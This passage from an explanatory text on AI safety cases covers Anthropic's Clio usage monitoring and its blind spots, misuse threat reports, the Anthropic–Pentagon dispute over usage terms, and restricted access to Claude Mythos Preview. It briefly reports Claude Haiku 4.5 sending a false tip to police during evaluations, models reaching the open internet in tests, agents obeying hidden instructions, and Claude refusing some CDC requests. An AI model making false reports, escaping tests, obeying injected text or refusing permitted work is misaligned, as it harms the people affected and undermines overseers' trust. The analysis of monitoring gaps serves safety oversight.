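Anthropic's safety staff also use Clio. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that used the same elaborate prompt. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to get past simple text matching, but Clio grouped their conversations by meaning.

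Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's existing classifiers. They had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for clusters where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their monsters' combat statistics. The classifiers had also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.

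These results are useful, but Anthropic already prohibited spam, explicit content and reselling, so Clio had found new patterns of known misuse. The team also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, to look for dangers nobody had anticipated. They write that this helped them refine their safety measures, but they don't name any danger it revealed. The evidence that Clio can find a wholly unforeseen harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can sort ordinary use.

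### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outside researchers ask their own questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts.

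The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes work. Consequential tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. This finding would give a developer whose hazard analysis treats Claude as a drafting aid good reason to revisit that analysis, much as OpenAI had to once it realised how many people wanted personal advice from ChatGPT.

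Results like this depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and nobody reads the conversations to check the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question forces Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The instructions for writing cluster descriptions also slightly favour descriptions that clearly describe harm. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made the clusters misleading. A developer that finds an alarming new cluster should therefore check a sample of the underlying conversations before changing its safety case.

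### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Clio works best on uses that many people share. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model each day, and ten of them could contribute to a catastrophe. A random sample of one million has about a 90% chance of containing none of the ten. If the sample did include one, Clio would probably put it in a cluster with harmless conversations on the same subject. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

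A classifier can check every conversation, but only for dangers the developer has described, and it faces a different difficulty. Suppose it catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones:

Real flags: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 a day

False flags: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 a day

Only about one flag in 10,000 is real. If a reviewer can judge 200 flags a day, the company needs 500 reviewers, and each will see a real case about once every 50 working days. Reviewers who see so few real cases may well dismiss one.

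A second check that keeps 99% of the real flags and only 1% of the false ones would leave about 1,000 flags, which five reviewers can handle. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a second model may wrongly flag a monster's combat statistics just as the first did.

The developer can also look for accounts with repeated flags. Suppose 150 million honest users each have 20 conversations a month. If false flags occur at random, only about 170 of those users will get three or more in a month, whereas a user with 20 malicious conversations almost certainly will. In practice, false flags are concentrated among certain users. A novelist who writes about poisoners, or a professional who tests companies' defences, may get one every day.

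Anthropic has had to search on this scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company was looking for models that had reached the open internet during tests. It found about one per 120 million transcripts. This search was easier than looking for an unknown use, because Anthropic knew what it wanted to find.

### What the threat reports show

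OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission.

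The cases vary widely in size and in how Anthropic found them:

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Accounts | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | 1 | Daily broadcasts |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 | Batches of 50 posts |
| Fake local news sites on six continents | Investigations already under way | 1 | At least 8,913 articles |
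| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | 29 | At least 300 false stories |
| Distillation by Alibaba | Not stated | Nearly 5,000 in one group | Over 151 million exchanges in all |

Internal work uncovered seven of the nine influence operations in the report, and outside tips led to the other two. OpenAI also relies on tips. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

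The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success. One account supplied about 70 fake news sites, while Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies. Banned operators may also return. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

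The reports seldom include what a safety case reviewer would most want to know, which is how long an operation ran before anyone noticed, but some details give a rough idea. A French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 organisations in a campaign that ran for a month on stolen access keys. The network of fake news sites was publishing by September 2025 and probably ran for more than two months, since Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards. Anthropic describes this disruption as early because the sites had attracted few real readers. Some of the cyberattacks in the same report took two or three hours from first access to data theft, so detecting them after weeks would be far too late for the victims.

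OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. In its report, Anthropic also finds familiar techniques, but argues that one person can now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. If that is right, a safety case can go wrong without any new type of attack, because its estimate of how many people can carry out the old types is out of date.

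Two of the biology cases come closest to unanticipated use. Researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to design new molecules, based on venoms and toxins, that might become painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through, as intended, because the company had built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic doesn't allege that they intended harm. It banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries.

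The classifier's failure to stop them doesn't refute a safety case about novices and known weapons, but it does show how much such a case leaves uncovered. Anthropic also looked beyond the classifier's list by searching 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it was concerned about. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search didn't depend on predicting which molecule someone would study, although Anthropic still had to decide whose activity to examine.

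### Why the reports can't show how much misuse there is

A threat report can describe only the operations a company caught, and it usually describes the most interesting of those. Anthropic acknowledges that its cases are not typical. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to publish more.

The people who get caught are also probably more careless than those who don't. Members of Iranian propaganda offices hid their location but repeatedly told Claude where they worked. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert influence operation whose members had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports. Anthropic notes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, because more capable ones can make dangerous work look beneficial.

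A developer could estimate how many operations it misses by comparing two independent ways of finding them, as ecologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose internal tools find 70 operations in a year, and outside tips point to 20, including ten the tools had already found. The tools caught half of the operations that outsiders knew about. If they caught half of all operations, there were 140, and the developer knows of only 80. The true number would probably be higher, because conspicuous operations are easier for everyone to find. A reviewer would learn more from an estimate like this than from a longer list of cases.

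### Traffic that monitoring doesn't reach

Some large customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with these contracts even from safety investigations. After Anthropic banned the platform for virologists, its users still reached Claude through partners with zero retention. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer its models safely in biology.

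The safety investigations that Tamkin and colleagues describe covered only part of the traffic sent directly to Anthropic's API, and none from customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service. Providers cannot monitor models that people run from downloaded weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operations may use several platforms and AI models, so each provider may see only part of the activity.

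The original Clio results and the 2026 pilot also leave out business and API customers, even though companies use the API to connect models to their own scaffolds. These published studies of ordinary use therefore give a good picture of how people chat with Claude but little information about what customers have built with it.

Monitoring can't show what users do with the answers either. A conversation may show that someone asked for a contract, but not whether they signed it. Anthropic can sometimes spot an influence campaign before its first post appears, but it has to rely on other companies and public sources to learn whether anyone read the posts.

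### Delay in a developer's own tests

Anthropic faces few of these obstacles when it tests its own models, since it has the transcripts and no customer's privacy to protect, but it can still be slow to notice a problem. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October in an account of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

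One case can't show how quickly Anthropic usually detects problems, and the two months include the time it took to tell the police. But that is twice as long as Clymer and colleagues allow for correcting a dangerous deployment. A developer that promises in its safety case to respond within a month needs evidence about how long detection takes. It could collect some by planting harmless test cases in its own traffic and measuring how long it takes to find them.

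### The privacy objection

People discuss illnesses, debts and company secrets with chatbots, and many wouldn't want the provider to study those conversations. Anthropic replies that such research needs only aggregate patterns. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that employees get no access to raw conversations in these studies. Before publishing the results of the 2026 pilot, the company gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed.

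In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this settles the matter. On a local copy of Clio, they showed that an outsider who already knew a little about a person could recover the medical history in up to 65% of artificial patient chats. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. Annamalai and colleagues answer that wider access for researchers gives more people the means and motive to attempt it. They want mathematical guarantees of privacy, which a rival system, Urania, offers.

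Aggregate analysis is a fairly convincing answer to privacy concerns about research, but that answer doesn't cover safety investigations. Tamkin and colleagues state that in those runs Anthropic leaves out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and can link the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff may then read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged. Linking results to accounts is hard to avoid, since a company has to identify an account before banning it. Users are protected by limits on who may look at the data and for what purpose, but outsiders have little means of checking whether staff respect those limits.

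Stronger privacy also makes small new uses harder for outsiders to see. After the audit, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. If the minimum rose from 50 users to 500, a new use shared by 300 people in the sample would not appear in the published results. Anthropic's safety staff could still find it, but independent researchers would not know about it unless the company told them.

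## Terms of use: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

When a developer can't monitor a customer, it may have to rely on written rules in a usage policy, licence or contract against the uses it considers unsafe. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon or the Department of War, gave Anthropic three days to drop two such rules from its terms for military use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems. The two sides were still in court in late November.

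### When a prohibition counts as evidence

A prohibition supports a safety case only to the extent that it reduces harmful use. Many people comply because they are honest or because their employer's lawyers insist. To stop someone who is willing to break the rule, all of the following must be true:

1. The terms name the use clearly enough for both sides to recognise a breach.
2. The developer detects the breach.
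3. The developer identifies the person or organisation responsible.
4. The sanction costs them something they care about.
5. They have no easy substitute, such as a new account or another company's model.

Suppose a policy clearly prohibits something that 1,000 customers want to do, and 900 comply voluntarily. The developer detects half of the 100 breaches, identifies the customer responsible in 80% of those, and imposes a sanction that hurts half of the customers it identifies. A quarter of the customers it hurts have no easy substitute. The sanctions then stop 100 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5 customers, and the other 95 carry on.

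These figures are invented, but they show why the value of a prohibition depends on the kind of harm. If each of the 1,000 customers would have given a few people bad tax advice, the policy prevents about 90% of the harm, and a safety case can reasonably count that reduction. The 900 who comply matter much less if one customer could cause a catastrophe, because anyone planning a mass killing is almost certainly among the other 100.

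Either way, the developer needs evidence for each figure. The test of account bans in Clymer and colleagues' example would provide some evidence for the fifth condition's figure.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three parts. The first prohibits some uses for everyone, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers without permission and tracking people without their consent.

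The second part allows certain high-risk uses with conditions. For example, a company may use Claude to recommend which job applicants to reject, but a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The company must also tell the applicants that it used AI. If Claude controls a machine that could hurt someone, a person must be able to stop the machine at any time. Anthropic has widened its high-risk rules since 2025, when they applied only to outputs that reached consumers.

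The third part contains guidelines for particular products, including agents. Whoever builds or deploys an agent must make sure that everything it does through tools, browsers and connected systems complies with the policy. An OpenClaw user whose agent obeys a stranger's hidden instructions could therefore be in breach despite being the victim. The rule doesn't help the user notice those instructions.

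OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) are shorter than Anthropic's and leave more to case-by-case approval. The table compares the two companies' rules. The starting date for Anthropic's rules comes from ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 12 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| High-stakes decisions about people | Review by a qualified person, plus disclosure | No automation without human review |
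| Agents | Customer must keep the agent's actions within the policy | No separate rule |
| Military use | Weapons work prohibited, but some governments can negotiate their own terms | Needs OpenAI's review and approval |
| Passing on access to the models | Prohibited without authorisation | Needs OpenAI's prior approval |
| Sanctions | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, termination | Loss of access or other penalties |

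The companies differ in how they try to bind their customers' customers. Anthropic applies its policy directly to anyone who uses a product that contains Claude. But it doesn't require the product's maker to disclose that the product uses Claude, so someone chatting with a shop's assistant may be subject to rules they have no way of finding. In practice, Anthropic's power is over the shop, whose account it can suspend.

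OpenAI concentrates on the companies between it and the end user. Since November, it has required prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to its models, but not for an ordinary app that uses a model for its own features. Until November 2022, it went much further and required developers to register their applications, which let it assess each use before it began. It then switched to looking for violations afterwards.

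### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public account of the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

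Anthropic's terms for this work were already looser than its public policy. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training and testing had convinced the company that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also objected on ethical grounds, saying that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was never written to address, and that giving up the limits would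 betray the founders' purpose in starting the company.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

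Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Once it had supplied a model, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a tool that scored prompts for risk, but the tool could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. If an official had used Claude to search millions of Americans' messages, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. So although the prohibition named this use, it was weak evidence that the use would not happen.

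The rule still had some value, because the Pentagon has lawyers and inspectors, and answers to Congress and the courts. Its officials spent months trying to remove the rule from the contract, which suggests that they expected to have to follow it. If they had planned to break it in secret, they could have left it in. They may, however, have cared more about the principle than about either prohibited use.

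### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that decisions about war belong to people voters can remove. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander defending a ship against a swarm of drones can't stop to ask whether an automatic gun counts as lethal autonomous warfare. A Pentagon official told the court that Anthropic had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

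The Pentagon also argued that it had no plans to do either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions had little practical effect on the Pentagon. But accepting them would have let a company add its own limits to those set by Congress, and other suppliers might then have asked for the same.

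Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing the limits of its product. A manufacturer that refuses to certify a ten-tonne crane for 15 tonnes isn't taking control of the building site. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he later promised to keep providing models at nominal cost during the move.

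The comparison with a crane works for the reliability argument but not for the ethical one. Testing can show whether Claude tells soldiers from civilians well enough, and a better model might pass, but testing can't show whether a government should search its citizens' messages. A more reliable model would make that surveillance more effective. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special authority on what the law should permit.

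The government therefore has the stronger claim to decide what its forces may lawfully do, and Anthropic to decide what it will vouch for. Both can act on those claims if the government is free to buy elsewhere and the company is free not to sell. Buying elsewhere would have been difficult for the Pentagon in February. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Claude had until recently been the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That dependence supports the government's worry about suppliers that set conditions on use, but it is also a reason to have more than one supplier.

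If Anthropic had written a safety case and accepted "all lawful uses", the scope of that case would have included a use that its own tests suggested Claude couldn't handle. Anthropic would have had to show that this use was safe or leave that argument to the Pentagon, much as Barrett and colleagues found that RobotCorp needed its own safety case. The Pentagon could have started one, since it and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations.

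### The designation and the two courts

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government had never before used this label against an American company, according to Quartz (2026).

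Developers can normally penalize users who break their terms, but here the Pentagon could penalize Anthropic more heavily. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times what the contract could have brought in. A smaller company might have given in, so a safety case that relies on a contractual limit should include an assessment of whether the developer can afford to insist on it.

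The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law at issue in her court concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Two days after writing the memo that called Anthropic hostile, the official responsible emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to an agreement.

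The government also changed its account of the danger. It first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. It later conceded that real-time access was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version before delivering it.

The second argument succeeded in Washington, where the federal appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US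 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic won the San Francisco ruling partly because it cannot interfere with a model once the Pentagon has it, but this also makes its prohibition weak evidence in a safety case. Anthropic could make the limits much stronger by training Claude Gov to refuse the two prohibited uses. However, the majority in the Washington ruling thought the Pentagon had reason to fear something close to that.

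Government lawyers also cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, and Lin saw no evidence of malice. Still, a military customer has good reason to dislike refusals it can't predict. A developer could reduce the conflict by listing in the contract what the model will refuse and letting the customer test the model before accepting delivery.

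For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it for defence work, though they may still use it for other business. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that the government had already backed away in court from Hegseth's wider ban.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged that it would probably agree to. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings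 that favoured the executive.

### What other companies accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". AiNews' *Pentagon Labels Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk as OpenAI Revises Defense AI Deal* reports that OpenAI then revised the agreement because of the dispute over surveillance.

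OpenAI's public rules now restrict much the same uses as Anthropic's two limits. OpenAI requires national security customers to preserve human judgment over the use of force and prohibits mass domestic surveillance. Requiring human judgment is less strict than prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare, since a person could exercise some judgment by approving a list of targets in advance.

Outsiders also can't infer from these rules what the Pentagon may do. OpenAI notes in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. A reviewer of a safety case would need to see the contract itself.

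If another company's model takes over the work that Anthropic refused, Anthropic's safety case still holds because its model is not involved. But the people the limits were meant to protect are no safer, and they are worse off if the replacement is less reliable. Anthropic's refusal reduces the overall risk only if the Pentagon can't find a substitute or other companies insist on similar limits.

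### Llama and the Chinese military

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon that it could refuse to change, but Meta had no such relationship with the Chinese researchers who adapted its open-weight model Llama for military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a team including researchers from China's Academy of Military Science had used an early version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised.

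Outsiders could discover the breach and identify those responsible because the researchers had published a paper about their work. A team that published nothing might never have been noticed. Even knowing who was responsible, Meta could not switch off a downloaded copy, and a lawsuit against a foreign army's research institute had little chance of success.

A research paper is weak evidence that Chinese forces gained much from Llama. Meta replied that one outdated American model hardly mattered, given how much China was spending on AI. Meta's claim is easier to believe in December 2026, when the best open-weight model is Chinese. But the claim is about how much Llama helped China, and would hold equally well if Meta had never prohibited military use.

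Days after the report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use for American agencies and contractors working on national security. The exception mattered to organisations that would have respected the ban, but not to the Chinese researchers, who had ignored it.

### What terms can do in a safety case

Terms of use are most useful for stating which uses the developer has assessed. Through its two exclusions, Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it would not vouch for, so anyone who went ahead would have known that they needed their own evidence. An exclusion can't excuse a developer from analysing a use that it plainly expects, as OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shows. An exclusion is more informative if the developer gives its reasons, because a use it has tested and found unreliable calls for a different response from one it has never examined.

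Terms of use also give a company grounds to remove a customer. A company that cuts off a paying customer without grounds in the contract may be breaching the contract itself. Anthropic did not have to prove that the researchers designing toxin-based molecules intended harm, because it could ban them for their location alone.

Terms of use seldom stop a determined user, so a developer shouldn't count a prohibition as a safeguard unless it has measured how often people break it and what happens to them afterwards. It should also treat removing a prohibition as a change to the safety case. Anthropic was willing to drop most of its remaining restrictions for the Pentagon, and dropping each one would have added uses that Anthropic needed to test before the safety case could cover them.

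## Structured access: Claude Mythos Preview and vetted users

Under terms of use, customers agree not to do certain things with a model they already have. A developer can also decide who gets the model and for what purpose, and keep it on its own servers so that it can withdraw access later. In April 2026 Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for a public release. OpenAI runs a similar programme for security professionals, and since June the US government has also influenced who gets new models first.

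### Lending a model without handing it over

In this approach, called structured access, the developer lets people use the model remotely but keeps the model file, which people could otherwise copy and change. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compares the approach to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it however they liked.

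Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model, for what and how often. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from retraining the model to remove its refusals, or from training a copy on its answers. The developer needs both, because use controls do little if a user can make a version without them.

A developer can control uses through the application procedure as well as through the model. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggested that a safety case might exclude medical diagnosis. Shevlane points out that a developer could enforce such a limit by turning away applicants who want the model for diagnosis, without removing medicine from the training data. If an applicant lied, the developer could still notice the medical questions and close the account.

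OpenAI ran its GPT-3 models in roughly this way. It considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords; prohibited others, such as spam; and judged the rest case by case. A chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable, but OpenAI didn't want customers to build open-ended chatbots. In November 2022 it released one itself, ChatGPT. A developer that starts with a narrow set of uses will usually have commercial reasons to widen it.

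### How vetting shrinks the assessed envelope

The developer of a public chat model has to consider almost any request. With structured access, a developer can start with a short list of users and purposes, analyse those, and extend the list only when it has evidence that doing so is safe. An unanticipated use can then come only from an approved user who departs from the stated purpose, or from someone who gains access without permission.

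A limit on total risk is also easier to meet with fewer users. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues set a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year, which allows an average of 10⁻¹⁵ per user for 100 million users. If 10,000 vetted people use the model, the average can be 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁻¹¹, or 10,000 times as much. But vetted users often get a more capable model with fewer safeguards, so each may also be able to do much more damage.

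### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave organisations responsible for important software access to the model. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and attributed its hacking skill to its general coding ability.

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. Anthropic therefore couldn't make an inability argument or a convincing safeguards argument for a public release, and it restricted access while it worked on better safeguards.

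Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defensive security work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). So Anthropic chose them both for how much harm they could prevent and for how far it could trust them.

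### Whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic said

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust the company. If Mythos was no better than other models, the restrictions kept a useful tool from defenders for no good reason.

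Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The review combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some critics had considered the two models equal, partly because of tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

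The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the credits paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed.

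This difference mostly supports Anthropic's decision. Defenders outside the programme could already find many flaws with public models, while attackers also need working exploits, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in writing those. The restriction still disadvantaged other defenders, because a model that can write an exploit can also check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms may have been Mythos Preview's main advantage for people searching their own code.

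### How many flaws the programme fixed

After the first month, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By October the programme had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

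Outsiders can check the open-source part of this work best. Anthropic searches open-source projects itself with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a public dashboard. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
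| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside review.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower number of repairs, with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a separate list of individual flaws. The ledger and the dashboard had differed before. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger in September, when the dashboard showed 421, and suspected that nobody was checking the data carefully. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of them.

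VulnCheck's comparison of 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws is too harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws nobody has reported to them. By Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws it had reported. Both counts also leave out the partners' own products. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that a flaw Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs in its own software is never counted.

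Even by the more generous count, most of the reported flaws had still not been fixed. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The number of repairs measures the programme's benefit but is poor evidence of whether the restrictions kept the model away from attackers.

### The people who got in without permission

A small group gained access to Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group had been using the model since the release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later.

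Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems. Anthropic's wording suggests it may have learned of the intrusion from journalists, though it could have known earlier and said nothing.

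The weak point was a supplier to Anthropic, so the incident doesn't show that any Glasswing partner was careless or dishonest. But partners have contractors and suppliers too. A list of approved organisations shows who is supposed to use the model, but more people can technically reach it. Anthropic's security requirements for partners address part of this problem, but they can't stop an intruder who comes through Anthropic's own vendor.

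A safety case for Mythos Preview would have included the claim that only vetted organisations could use it, which was false almost from the start. The top-level claim that the model would not contribute to a catastrophic attack apparently stayed true, but partly because the unvetted users did not attack anyone, and a developer can't count on that as a safety margin.

Structured access did limit the damage in one respect. As far as the reports show, the group used the model without copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which would have been impossible if the group had taken the weights.

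### Identity checks and tiers

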